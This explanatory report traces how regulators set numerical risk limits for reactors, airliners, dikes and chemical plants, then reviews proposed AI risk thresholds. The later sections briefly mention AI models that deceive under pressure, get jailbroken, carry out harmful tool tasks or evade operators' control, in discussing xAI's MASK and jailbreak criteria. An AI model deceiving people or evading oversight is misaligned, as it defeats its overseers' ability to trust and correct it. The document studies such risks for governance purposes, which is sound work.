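Later estimates could also change greatly. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed to Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. The original calculations put the likelihood of an accident at Watts Bar at about 13 times that at Sequoyah, and recalculation cut the difference to a factor of two. A campaign group has reason to pick striking cases, and plants with the same design can have real differences. Still, a change that large suggests that an assessor needs to examine how analysts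 reached a figure before comparing it with a limit.

In March 1979, two months after the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident began with minor faults, which the operators made worse by misreading their instruments and turning off the emergency cooling. Licensing had concentrated on large pipe breaks rather than accidents like this one. A presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry both recommended that the NRC explain more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be.

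### The safety goals of 1986

The advisory committee produced a trial set of goals in 1980. For many of the risks, it proposed both an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower level to aim for. It based some of these figures on a comparison with coal plants, whose pollution would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. The committee therefore set its upper limit for delayed cancer deaths from nuclear power at 10 for the same amount of electricity, and its goal at fewer than two.

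Others chose different comparisons. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed an upper bound of one death per 10,000 people per year, about the risk people normally accept in daily life. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed a limit ten times lower, one in 100,000, which it considered too small to raise a person's yearly risk of death significantly.

The NRC held two workshops with industry, public-interest groups and academics in 1981, published a draft for comment in 1982 and began testing a revised version in 1983. In August 1986 it adopted two qualitative goals. The first was that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. The second was that their risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

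To measure this, the NRC decided that the risk from a plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of comparable risks that people already face. It applied the rule to two kinds of death:

- Prompt deaths from a reactor accident, for the average person within a mile of the plant. Other accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans each year. One-thousandth of that is 5 in ten million, or one in two million a year.
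- Cancer deaths, for people within ten miles. Cancer from all other causes killed about 2 in 1,000 Americans each year. One-thousandth of that is 2 in a million, or one in 500,000 a year.

If 100,000 people live within ten miles of a plant, about 200 of them will die of cancer each year anyway. The goal allows the plant to add an average of 0.2 deaths a year, or one every five years.

The NRC took the background rates from statistics but chose the 0.1 per cent itself. Many industry commenters preferred 1 per cent, which would have allowed ten times the risk. The NRC considered 0.1 per cent low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry, and added that a risk above it would not necessarily be significant.

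The goals also leave out some of the harm. They limit the average risk per person, so a plant near a million people could cause 100 times as many deaths as a plant near 10,000 and still meet the goals. They set no limit on land contamination, although NRC staff, citing Chernobyl, later said it could have a major effect on society. The 1983 version excluded sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring the risk. That exclusion is serious for an assessor of AI misuse, since deliberate attackers are the main concern.

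Checking a plant directly against the health goals is laborious. Analysts have to predict the weather, where people would be and how quickly they could leave. The NRC therefore developed surrogate limits that depend mostly on the plant:

| Event | Limit | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year | Proposed in 1986; work to define "large" ended in 1993 |
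| Severe damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Benchmark since 1990 |
| Containment failure once the core is damaged | 1 in 10 | Approved in 1990 for a new generation of designs |
| Large release before people nearby can evacuate | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | Guideline for changes to existing plants since the late 1990s |

A surrogate can change a policy without anyone deciding to change it. NRC staff gave up trying to define a large release after finding that every definition made the one-in-a-million limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to represent. An AI company that derives a capability threshold from a limit on harm would need to check that the threshold isn't much stricter or looser than that limit.

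The limit on core damage also applies to each reactor separately. If 100 reactors each only just met it, the country could expect one damaged core per century.

### Britain's three zones

In Britain, a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a reactor proposed for the Suffolk coast, led to published limits on risk. Nuclear inspectors had already issued their Safety Assessment Principles in 1979, according to a later edition archived by the regulator ONR. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the inquiry, argued in his 1986 report that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that people had too little information to understand how officials regulated nuclear safety. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk.

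HSE published the document in February 1988 and revised it in 1992, after public comment and a second inquiry, which concerned a reactor at Hinkley Point. The document distinguished a "tolerable" risk from an "acceptable" one. People tolerate a risk to secure a benefit, provided that somebody controls it and keeps trying to reduce it. They accept a risk if they are willing to take it more or less as it is.

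This distinction produces three zones. In the top zone, the risk is intolerable, and nobody may take it in ordinary circumstances, even if meeting the limit would put the employer out of business. In the middle zone, the risk is tolerable only if the employer has made it as low as reasonably practicable. In the bottom zone, the risk is broadly acceptable, and the regulator need not ask for further improvements as long as the precautions stay in place.

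HSE set the boundaries as a yearly chance of death for one person, and explained where each came from.

HSE set the boundary between tolerable and intolerable risk for workers at about 1 in 1,000. It looked at the most dangerous ordinary jobs, such as mining at the coal face, roofing and offshore oil work, and found that this was the highest risk any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more.

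HSE set the limit for a member of the public living near a hazardous plant at 1 in 10,000, reasoning that it should be at least ten times stricter than the limit for a worker. It then observed that 1 in 10,000 was also about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. This comparison supported the limit, but the factor of ten was HSE's own judgement.

HSE treated a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. This was about the same as the risk of being electrocuted at home, and a hundredth of the risk from traffic. HSE judged that a risk this small doesn't worry people or change how they behave, provided they benefit from it and proper precautions are in place.

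Michael Barnes, who ran the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted a public limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for any large industrial plant but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because designers could now achieve it. The benchmark thus reflected what technology allowed as well as what people would tolerate. (HSE also considered accidents that kill many people, for which it drew on studies of other large hazards.)

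These comparisons show which risks people already tolerate, which may differ from those they should tolerate. A roofer is paid and can quit, whereas a family near a reactor may have had no say in the risk it faces. HSE acknowledged that people can reasonably fear one hazard more than another that is equally likely, and it treated the figures as an aid to public decisions.

### What the numbers changed

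During the trial of the American goals that began in 1983, the Commission told its staff to keep basing licensing decisions only on compliance with the regulations. Staff compared a few past decisions with the goals and found them generally consistent, though the result depended on how they handled uncertainty. Under the final policy, the goals could be one factor in a licensing decision but not the sole basis. In 1990 the Commission said that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, even though the plants it had sampled appeared to do better than the health goals.

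The NRC used the numbers mainly to judge its own rules. The advisory committee had recommended asking whether plants built under the regulations met the goals as a group. If they did not, the regulations would need tightening, even if every plant complied with them. NRC staff noted in a 2000 paper that the policy "was not a regulation" but had influenced regulatory decisions, especially on backfits. Staff use the core-damage figure, for example, to help decide whether a proposed improvement is large enough to justify a full study of costs and benefits. The NRC also expects owners of plants whose chance of core damage is above one in 10,000 to propose only changes that do not increase it.

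British limits came closer to deciding cases, because a risk above the upper limit was in principle intolerable. But inspectors still granted a licence only when a plant's design and safety case satisfied them. EDF Energy's later *Review of PSA Results*, submitted for a new French-designed reactor, likewise treats meeting numerical targets as support for the wider argument that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. HSE warned readers not to take a calculated risk of one in a million literally. The figure meant the event was about a hundred times less likely than familiar dangers such as a fatal car crash.

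HSE also limited the reliability that a plant's owner could claim for a computer-based safety system. Software is hard to test exhaustively, so the best claim anyone could justify was about one failure in 10,000 demands. An owner who needed better reliability had to add a simpler, separate backup. HSE could set this limit without deciding how much risk the public should bear, because the limit depended on what testing could show.

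Both countries adopted numbers late. The United States set its goals 32 years after the Atomic Energy Act, when about 100 reactors were already running. Britain had about 35 reactors in 1992, some near the end of their lives, and their designers had not used modern methods of estimating risk. HSE said the danger from these plants already existed and the country in effect accepted it, subject to continuing reviews. Owners had to compare old reactors with modern standards and make any improvements that were reasonably practicable.

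This history shows that regulators can decide without a numerical limit, but not that their decisions were always right. They also had powers that an AI assessor lacks. British inspectors aimed to spend at least a quarter of their time on site, and a reactor that had shut down for its periodic inspection could not restart without their consent. The NRC could refuse a licence or order changes to a plant that was already licensed.

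Regulators set the limits in both countries, rather than the companies that had to meet them. Congress had given the American commissioners authority to decide what protection was adequate. In Britain, HSE answered to a commission whose members represented employers, workers, local authorities and the public, and the law barred that commission from interfering in individual licences. The public played little part in setting the British figures. Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament, mentions comments on the first version from only 24 organisations and individuals. HSE did not think that publishing limits had settled whether the country should have nuclear power, and wrote that Parliament and the public should weigh the benefits against the risks.

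## Where the limits in aviation, chemical plants and flood defence came from

Nuclear regulators set their limits mostly by comparing the risk from reactors with the risks from traffic, cancer and dangerous jobs. Officials responsible for airliners, dikes and chemical plants started from other evidence. Their derivations are short enough to check by hand, and each includes at least one figure that someone chose rather than derived.

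### The one-in-a-billion rule

The aviation limit goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document for aircraft makers, reconstructs how British regulators reached it:

1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. They roughly estimated that 10 per cent of those accidents came from faults in the design of the aircraft's systems. Such faults should therefore cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours.
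3. Adding up the probabilities of every catastrophic fault proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 of them.
4. They divided one in ten million equally among the 100, which gave each fault a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

Only the first step is based on a count of accidents. The figure of 100 was assumed for convenience, and the result depends on it. If an aircraft had 1,000 such faults, each exactly at the limit, they would together cause one accident per million hours, the same rate as for all causes combined in the first step.

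The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a slightly different account. It says systems were causing four accidents per ten million hours, and regulators set the target at one to improve on that record. By this account the limit required a fourfold improvement, whereas by the FAA's it roughly matched what airliners already achieved.

The limit is also less strict than it sounds. Suppose airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours a year each over 30 years, a total of 90 million hours. A single fault at the limit has about a 9 per cent chance of causing an accident in that time. If there really were 100 faults at the limit, they would cause about nine accidents.

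The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the figures because aircraft designed under them have had an acceptable record. But it warns that the figures are not goals for the accident rate, and it doesn't let a manufacturer rely on them alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be. A fault whose calculated probability meets the one-in-a-billion figure is still unacceptable if experience suggests that it can happen.

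For some equipment, such as emergency exits and lighting, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of a probability, because evacuations vary too much for it to define suitable scenarios. It also considers it infeasible at present to quantify flight crew errors. The one-in-a-billion rule covers the part of the risk for which engineers have usable failure statistics.

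### What another metre of dike is worth

On 1 February 1953 a storm surge broke dikes in the south-western Netherlands in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. Until then, according to TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, a teaching text, engineers had strengthened dikes from practical experience, without designing them for a specified level of safety. The government appointed a group of hydraulic engineers, the Delta Committee, to prevent another such disaster. One of the committee's advisers, the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam, had to work out how high the dikes should be.

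Tide records from 1888 to 1937 showed that each additional bit of height made a flood rarer by a constant factor, with no sign of a maximum. No dike could therefore be completely safe. Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, treated the choice of height as a problem of cost. The best dike is the one for which the cost of building, plus the money needed to cover all future flood losses, is lowest. In its simplest form, his solution for the extra height X is:

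X = (1/α) × ln(p₀Vα / rk)

Here p₀ is the yearly chance that the sea overtops the existing dike, V is the value of everything behind it, k is the cost of raising it another metre, r is the interest rate minus the rate of economic growth, and α measures how quickly floods become rarer with height.

His cautious inputs for the heart of Holland show how the balance works. The existing dikes were 4.25 metres high, and the sea had a 0.0038 chance of overtopping them each year, or about once in 260 years. A flood would destroy goods worth 10 billion guilders, so the expected loss was 38 million guilders a year. At 2 per cent interest, covering that loss for ever would take a fund of 1.9 billion. Raising the dikes by a metre would cost 42 million and make a flood about 13 times rarer, reducing the necessary fund to roughly 140 million. A second metre would cost the same and save about 130 million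 more, leaving a fund of about 10 million. A third would cost 42 million but save less than 10 million. The best increase under his formula is 1.83 metres, which gives a dike about 6.1 metres high.

Van Dantzig then allowed for the slow sinking of the land and doubled V to account for things without a market price, including lives. With every input at its most pessimistic, the answer was 6.73 metres. He considered that combination excessive and suggested about 6 metres would be safe enough.

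Doubling V adds only 27 centimetres, because the formula uses the logarithm of V, but those 27 centimetres halve the chance of a flood. Doubling the 1953 losses in the same way would have meant valuing each of the dead at about a million guilders, far more than he thought anyone would accept as a general norm. He could find no scientific basis for the factor and wrote that it "requires a decision by the responsible authorities rather than by scientists". He added that part of this decision was already hidden in the choice of the other uncertain inputs.

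He also doubted whether expected loss was the right thing to minimise. Averages make sense for an insurer with thousands of similar policies, but a country has few risks comparable to losing its most populous region.

Dutch law eventually specified the water level that each dike had to withstand. The standards ranged from a level expected once in 1,250 years along the upper rivers to one expected once in 10,000 years around Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague.

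Economists later criticised van Dantzig's method. Eijgenraam (2009), in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, objects that the method returns to the same probability of flooding after each investment, although the country behind the dike keeps getting richer. If the property at risk doubles, a fixed probability doubles the expected loss. Eijgenraam would keep the expected loss within a constant range, so floods would have to become rarer as wealth grew. The press release for an earlier study, *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam and Morks, 2006), called the method behind the legal standards incomplete and incorrect.

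Fairness is a separate problem. The thesis *How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008) points out that a cost-benefit study based on market prices takes the existing distribution of wealth as given, so a millionaire's preferences count for more than a poor person's. Under van Dantzig's formula, a polder with half as much property is allowed twice the chance of flooding, even if the same number of people live there. In 2014 the Dutch government introduced new standards, which *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands* describes as based on risk to individuals and groups as well as economic loss.

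### One in a million near Dutch factories

The Dutch had already limited the risk to individuals and groups near chemical plants. *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands* (Ale, 2023), a history by someone who took part, traces the policy to a series of explosions in the 1970s. Explosions killed 28 people at Flixborough in England in 1974 and 14 at Beek in the Netherlands in 1975. In 1978 a tanker exploded at Los Alfaques in Spain and killed more than 200, most of them Dutch by Ale's account. Meanwhile, more and more Dutch filling stations were applying to sell liquefied petroleum gas (LPG).

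The first rule, in 1978, limited the number of houses by their distance from an LPG tank and contained no probabilities. It allowed none within 25 metres, up to two between 25 and 50 metres, up to eight between 50 and 100, and up to 15 between 100 and 150.

Officials came to want a numerical limit because they needed a reason to stop looking for safer alternatives. Ale explains that if safety alone decides between the alternatives, and one of them is not to undertake the activity at all, the government may have to forbid it. The chairman of the committee preparing the LPG policy asked whether the search could end somewhere. The government could end it by declaring some remaining risk acceptable for every hazard of this kind. The cabinet sent limits for LPG to parliament in 1984 and extended the approach to other hazards later in the decade.

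Individual risk is one person's yearly chance of being killed by the hazard. The Dutch government based its limit for this risk on the lowest natural death rate, which is roughly one in 10,000 a year, among children aged about 10 to 14. It decided that a hazardous site should add no more than 1 per cent to this rate, which gives a limit of one in a million a year. It applied a similar limit to radiation. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Principles of radiation protection* (1994) explains that the limit of one in a million for a single source came from a ceiling of one in 100,000 for all sources together.

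The Dutch 1 per cent rule would have allowed 100 times the risk if it had been based on the average person instead of the safest age group. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the background risk of death at about one in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, and 1 per cent of that is one in 10,000.

A limit on individual risk, like the American nuclear goals, doesn't restrict how many people one accident may kill. Regulators therefore also limit societal risk, the yearly chance of a single event that kills many people. They plot it as an FN curve, which shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. To draw one for a chemical plant, an analyst lists the possible accidents, estimates the frequency and death toll of each, and adds up the frequencies of those that kill at least ten people, at least 100, and so on. The limit is a second line on the graph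 that the plant's curve should stay below.

The Dutch line was F = 10⁻³/N², where F is the highest yearly frequency allowed for accidents that kill N or more people. An accident that kills ten or more may happen at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 or more at most once in ten million. Because N is squared, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer. This was a policy choice, meant to reflect the observation that the public gives much more weight to the size of a disaster than to its probability.

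Ale reports that about 800 LPG stations exceeded the limits and that the government had money to deal with only 204. Officials postponed the rest and drew up an inventory of such cases only after a fireworks explosion killed 23 people in Enschede in 2000. The environmental agency PBL counted at least 37,000 residents whose risk was above one in a million, mostly near airports and LPG stations. A new aviation law allowed a risk of one in 100,000 for airports.

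A scientific committee of the Health Council of the Netherlands also questioned whether one set of limits could suit every hazard. *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) accepts fixed limits for routine problems but argues that they don't work for a risk that is poorly understood, spreads across countries or generations, and comes from an activity of great importance to society. Its example is climate change. For such risks, it recommends that the government hear from the affected parties whether the benefits outweigh the risks and how both are distributed. The committee also left it to the government, not the assessor, to decide whether a risk is tolerable.

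### Canvey Island and the 50-death criterion

Britain derived its limit for large accidents from a decision about one place. Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, had a cluster of oil and gas installations, and in 1973 a company received permission to build another refinery there. After a public inquiry into whether to revoke the permission, ministers asked in 1976 for a study of the danger from all the installations, existing and proposed. Specialists from the Atomic Energy Authority made the estimates, and HSE concluded that the existing plants could keep operating and the proposed refineries could go ahead if the companies made certain improvements (Hansard, 1978).

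Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE later turned that judgement into a general criterion, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year.

The Canvey precedent supports this figure less firmly than it seems to, because it had also been used to support a looser limit. *Risks from the Transport of Explosives* (Williamson, 1992), an account by an HSE inspector, describes how an official study of dangerous cargoes had relied a year earlier on the same risk that Britain had tolerated at Canvey. The study also took a frequency of one in 5,000 a year, but for accidents that kill 500 people. It then drew a line on which accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. On that line, an accident that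 kills 50 could happen once in 500 years, ten times as often as the later criterion allows.

HSE's 2001 document gives only the single point. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, report that HSE guidance from 2012 extended it into a line with the same slope as the transport study's. They add that the criteria are not law, although industry has widely accepted them. The Dutch and British lines give very different answers:

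| Deaths in one accident | Dutch limit, per year | British limit, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

The Dutch limit is 500 times stricter than the British one at 50 deaths, and 10,000 times stricter at 1,000 deaths. Part of the gap comes from what the lines mean. A British plant below its line must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so the line marks the highest risk that the regulator might tolerate. But the Dutch and the British are unlikely to differ this much in how they feel about large accidents. Germany used neither line. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* describes how German authorities selected reference accidents by explicit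 rules and set safety distances from them, without assessing frequencies.

HSE treats new and existing dangers differently. It normally advises against new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's risk of death would exceed ten in a million a year. That is a tenth of the risk it calls intolerable for an existing plant. Refusing permission for a house costs much less than rebuilding a plant. HSE also warns that the 50-death criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a dam burst or a stadium crush.

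### Can researchers measure what people tolerate?

Ministers could call Canvey "just tolerable" without showing that the public agreed. Researchers in two traditions have tried to find out what the public tolerates, one group by studying people's behaviour and the other by asking them.

Chauncey Starr, who later proposed one of the nuclear limits, took the first approach in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit in dollars for activities such as hunting, smoking, flying and using electricity. He measured the benefit of a voluntary activity by what the average participant spent on it, and the benefit of an involuntary one by its contribution to a person's income.

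Starr concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. The accepted risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He suggested that people use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for other risks, which resembles the reasoning behind the Dutch limit.

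Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found relationships between risk and benefit that were very different from the cube law. A deeper objection is that people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested that objection in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and asked them about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Participants rated the benefits or the risks of each. They also said whether its present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be.

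The respondents considered most of the current risks too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society has already found an acceptable balance. Their ratings of current risk showed little systematic relation to their ratings of benefit. However, they accepted more risk from activities they rated as more beneficial, and from those that were voluntary or familiar. Starr therefore seems to have been right that benefit and choice matter, but wrong to infer the acceptable level from existing death rates.

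The survey could not provide a limit either. Seventy-six members of a civic organisation don't represent a country, and their answers were relative. Someone who wants nuclear power to be ten times safer has not named an acceptable probability, and may be wrong about how safe it is now. None of the limits in aviation, flood defence or the chemical industry came from a survey.

### Limits for a hazard without an accident record

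| Limit | Where the figure came from | What prompted it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Past accidents, divided among assumed faults | A new aircraft | British regulators, then the FAA |
| Dutch dikes | Building costs against expected losses | The 1953 flood | The government and parliament, advised by the Delta Committee |
| Dutch chemical sites | A share of the natural death rate | Explosions and the growth of LPG | The cabinet, with parliament |
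| British chemical sites | An earlier decision to tolerate a risk | A planning inquiry | Ministers, then HSE |

Behrens and Özcan observe in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that several dangerous industries got their limits surprisingly late, often only after an accident had harmed the public. The two Dutch cases fit that pattern. A new design, as with Concorde, or a contested planning decision, as with Canvey, can also lead to a limit without such an accident.

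Concorde also had no accident record of its own, so the regulators used the record of other aircraft. That was reasonable because Concorde would fly the same kind of journey and could fail in many of the same ways. An assessor who takes a limit from elsewhere for a less familiar hazard, as some people propose to do for AI, has to justify the comparison. HSE, for example, would not apply its own criterion for a chemical plant to a dam.

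Background death rates can provide a limit for any hazard, even a new technology, because they describe the people at risk rather than the hazard. They do not help estimate whether the technology meets that limit.

To use Van Dantzig's method, an assessor needs to know how often disasters of each size occur. Van Dantzig had 50 years of tide records. Without such a record, an assessor can still calculate how much a safeguard must reduce the chance of disaster to justify its cost. If a safeguard costs 10 million a year and the disaster would cost 10 billion, the safeguard pays for itself once it cuts the yearly chance of disaster by more than one in 1,000. Experts may be able to agree on whether the reduction exceeds that, even if they can't agree on the chance itself.

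A precedent like Canvey requires a government to have considered an estimate of the risk and openly accepted it. A survey requires neither accidents nor a precedent, but people asked about an unfamiliar hazard will mainly be judging the researchers' description of it.

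## The numerical risk limits proposed for AI

Several groups have argued that AI needs a numerical risk limit like those for reactors, airliners and chemical plants. Most of their proposals describe the form the limit should take and leave the figure to a regulator. The figures that do appear are usually examples or come from another industry.

### Figures meant as examples

Koessler and colleagues propose no figure. They think companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds until estimates of AI risk improve. In their review of other industries, the limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion, so asking that AI be "as safe as other industries" leaves the limit largely undefined.

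*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives two example limits. The first is a 10 per cent yearly chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. At exactly that risk each year, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be about 65 per cent. The second example, which the paper labels fictional, concerns a model that scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Its developer would need a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent. (The paper prints "below $500M", which is presumably a slip.)

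Their framework is more useful for linking three quantities: the tolerated risk, the model's capability and the strength of the safeguards. Fixing two of them determines the third. A developer that releases a model of known capability with known safeguards has therefore accepted some level of risk, even if it never calculated that level.

Campos and colleagues also treat the tolerated risk as a budget. A developer that allowed itself a 1 per cent yearly chance of a given harm might allot 0.7 per cent to cyberattacks and 0.3 per cent to biological weapons. An assessor could then add up the risks and check the total against the 1 per cent limit.

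Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including discrimination and mass unemployment, in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They state nearly all of them in words. For instance, a model crosses the weapons threshold if it is "substantially more useful" to someone planning an attack than the internet, scientific papers and manuals. They would like to see probabilities added, and offer templates with letters in place of figures. In one, AI speeds up AI research by y per cent and thereby raises the likelihood of losing control by z per cent. They leave the hard part, choosing y and z, to regulators working with companies, researchers and the people affected.

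Raman and colleagues do say how to treat an uncertain measurement. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of attackers' success, and a study estimates that the model multiplies success by 1.8, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 2.6. The central estimate is below the threshold, but the upper end of the interval is above it. They would have the developer run a larger study before concluding that the model is below the threshold.

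Raman and colleagues see no benefit that could justify an intolerable risk. But Campos and colleagues would let a developer depart from the norms of other industries if it justified doing so, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. An assessor who uses either group's limit needs to know whether the developer may justify exceeding it by citing the model's benefits.

### Limits borrowed from reactors and aircraft

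*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI be required to show that their risks are below a threshold, as nuclear reactor owners are. It cites the American benchmark for severe damage to a reactor core, one in 10,000 per reactor-year. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the same benchmark in discussing a hypothetical single project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work. It calls for explicit risk thresholds but leaves the figures to the project's board, which might tolerate less risk of an irreversible loss of control than of a dangerous concentration of power.

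The nuclear figure of one in 10,000 would be a poor choice for that bound, because regulators chose it for core damage, a much milder event than an AI catastrophe. A damaged core may not hurt anyone outside the plant, since the containment building may hold. The American limits on harm to the plant's neighbours are much stricter.

*Taking control* (2023), which proposes prohibiting the most powerful AI development unless there is evidence that it is safe, misstates the American nuclear rule on cancer. It describes the rule as requiring less than a 0.1 per cent chance that a reactor increases its neighbours' cancer risk. The rule limits the added risk to 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk that people already face, which allows one extra cancer death a year for every 500,000 people. A footnote in *Affirmative safety* explains this for the related rule on deaths from reactor accidents. If a regulator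 mistook the nuclear standard for a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of killing each person and applied that to AI, the limit would be 500 times looser than the real standard.

Aviation's limit of a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour is hard to apply to AI, which has no obvious counterpart to the flight-hour. Campos and colleagues convert the aviation limit to one catastrophic failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. If a regulator allowed a one in a billion chance of catastrophe per conversation, a chatbot that held a billion conversations a day could cause an average of one catastrophe a day and still meet the limit. If the regulator applied the same figure to the whole company per year, the limit would allow an average of one catastrophe in a billion years.

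### xAI's test scores

The developer xAI has published numbers that look like risk limits. Its August 2025 framework, quoted in the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, gave two "risk acceptance criteria" for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries and be dishonest in fewer than one in two cases on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise states as true.

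xAI's first criterion covers biology and chemistry, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. xAI measures it with an internal set of harmless and restricted questions. The second criterion is xAI's threshold for loss of control.

Neither criterion specifies a harm, the probability of that harm or a time period. A model that answers 4 per cent of restricted queries would pass, but that result doesn't measure how many people want a weapon, how many of them would ask this model, or whether its answers are the ones they need. A persistent attacker could also rephrase a refused question. If every attempt had an independent 4 per cent chance of success, 17 attempts would give the attacker an even chance of getting an answer. Real attempts aren't independent, but a limit on single queries doesn't account for repetition.

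The link between MASK and losing control of an AI is weaker still. A model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would pass, and one that never lied on the test might still evade its operators' control in some other setting. The blog's author, in a repost of the piece, wrote that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", in which an AI causes disaster by pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. xAI also didn't apply the criterion strictly. It wrote that the MASK results of one model, Grok Code Fast 1, raised no serious concerns because people would use it mainly for programming, although the criterion had no exception for programming models.

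The Future of Life Institute also found that xAI had not tied the numbers to any threat scenario or particular safeguard. Meta's framework, by contrast, describes catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that lead to them, but gives no probabilities. In its *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), the Institute called Meta's thresholds the only ones based on outcomes.

xAI has revised its framework twice since. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, promises quantitative thresholds for malicious use and loss of control, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June. Between the two, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) again reported test scores. The model complied with almost no harmful chat requests, and with at most 2 per cent when users tried to jailbreak it. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful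 tasks with tools, the violation rate was 30 per cent.

Such scores are still better audit criteria than "acceptable", because an auditor who had the questions could check whether a model passed, and another auditor would probably get a similar result. Other developers' frameworks are often vaguer. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading companies, including xAI, still "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds".

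### A limit for the death of everyone

Physicists had to consider what chance of human extinction would be acceptable long before AI developers did. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could find no calculation that might have produced this figure. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the figure up.

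Kent was writing about a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people had feared that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the chance of this over the collider's ten-year life was below one in 50 million, and called the result "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent multiplied it by the world's population, then six billion, and got an average of 120 deaths. He thought that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. A second group had described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew the remark after Kent objected. (The bounds were upper limits on the risk, and most physicists thought the true risk was zero.)

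Nobody had set an acceptable chance of destroying the Earth before the physicists did their calculations. Kent wanted society to agree on such limits in advance, with help from experts who had no stake in the experiment. He derived a limit from British policy on radioactive waste, which allowed at most a one in a million yearly chance of an event that might kill about five people. If the permitted probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing six billion is about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Kent argued that the risk should be far below that.

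He then included future people. The Earth may remain habitable for a billion years, and ten billion people at a time, each living 100 years, would make 10¹⁷ lives over that period. That is about ten million times the number of people alive today, and including them lowers the limit to 10⁻²².

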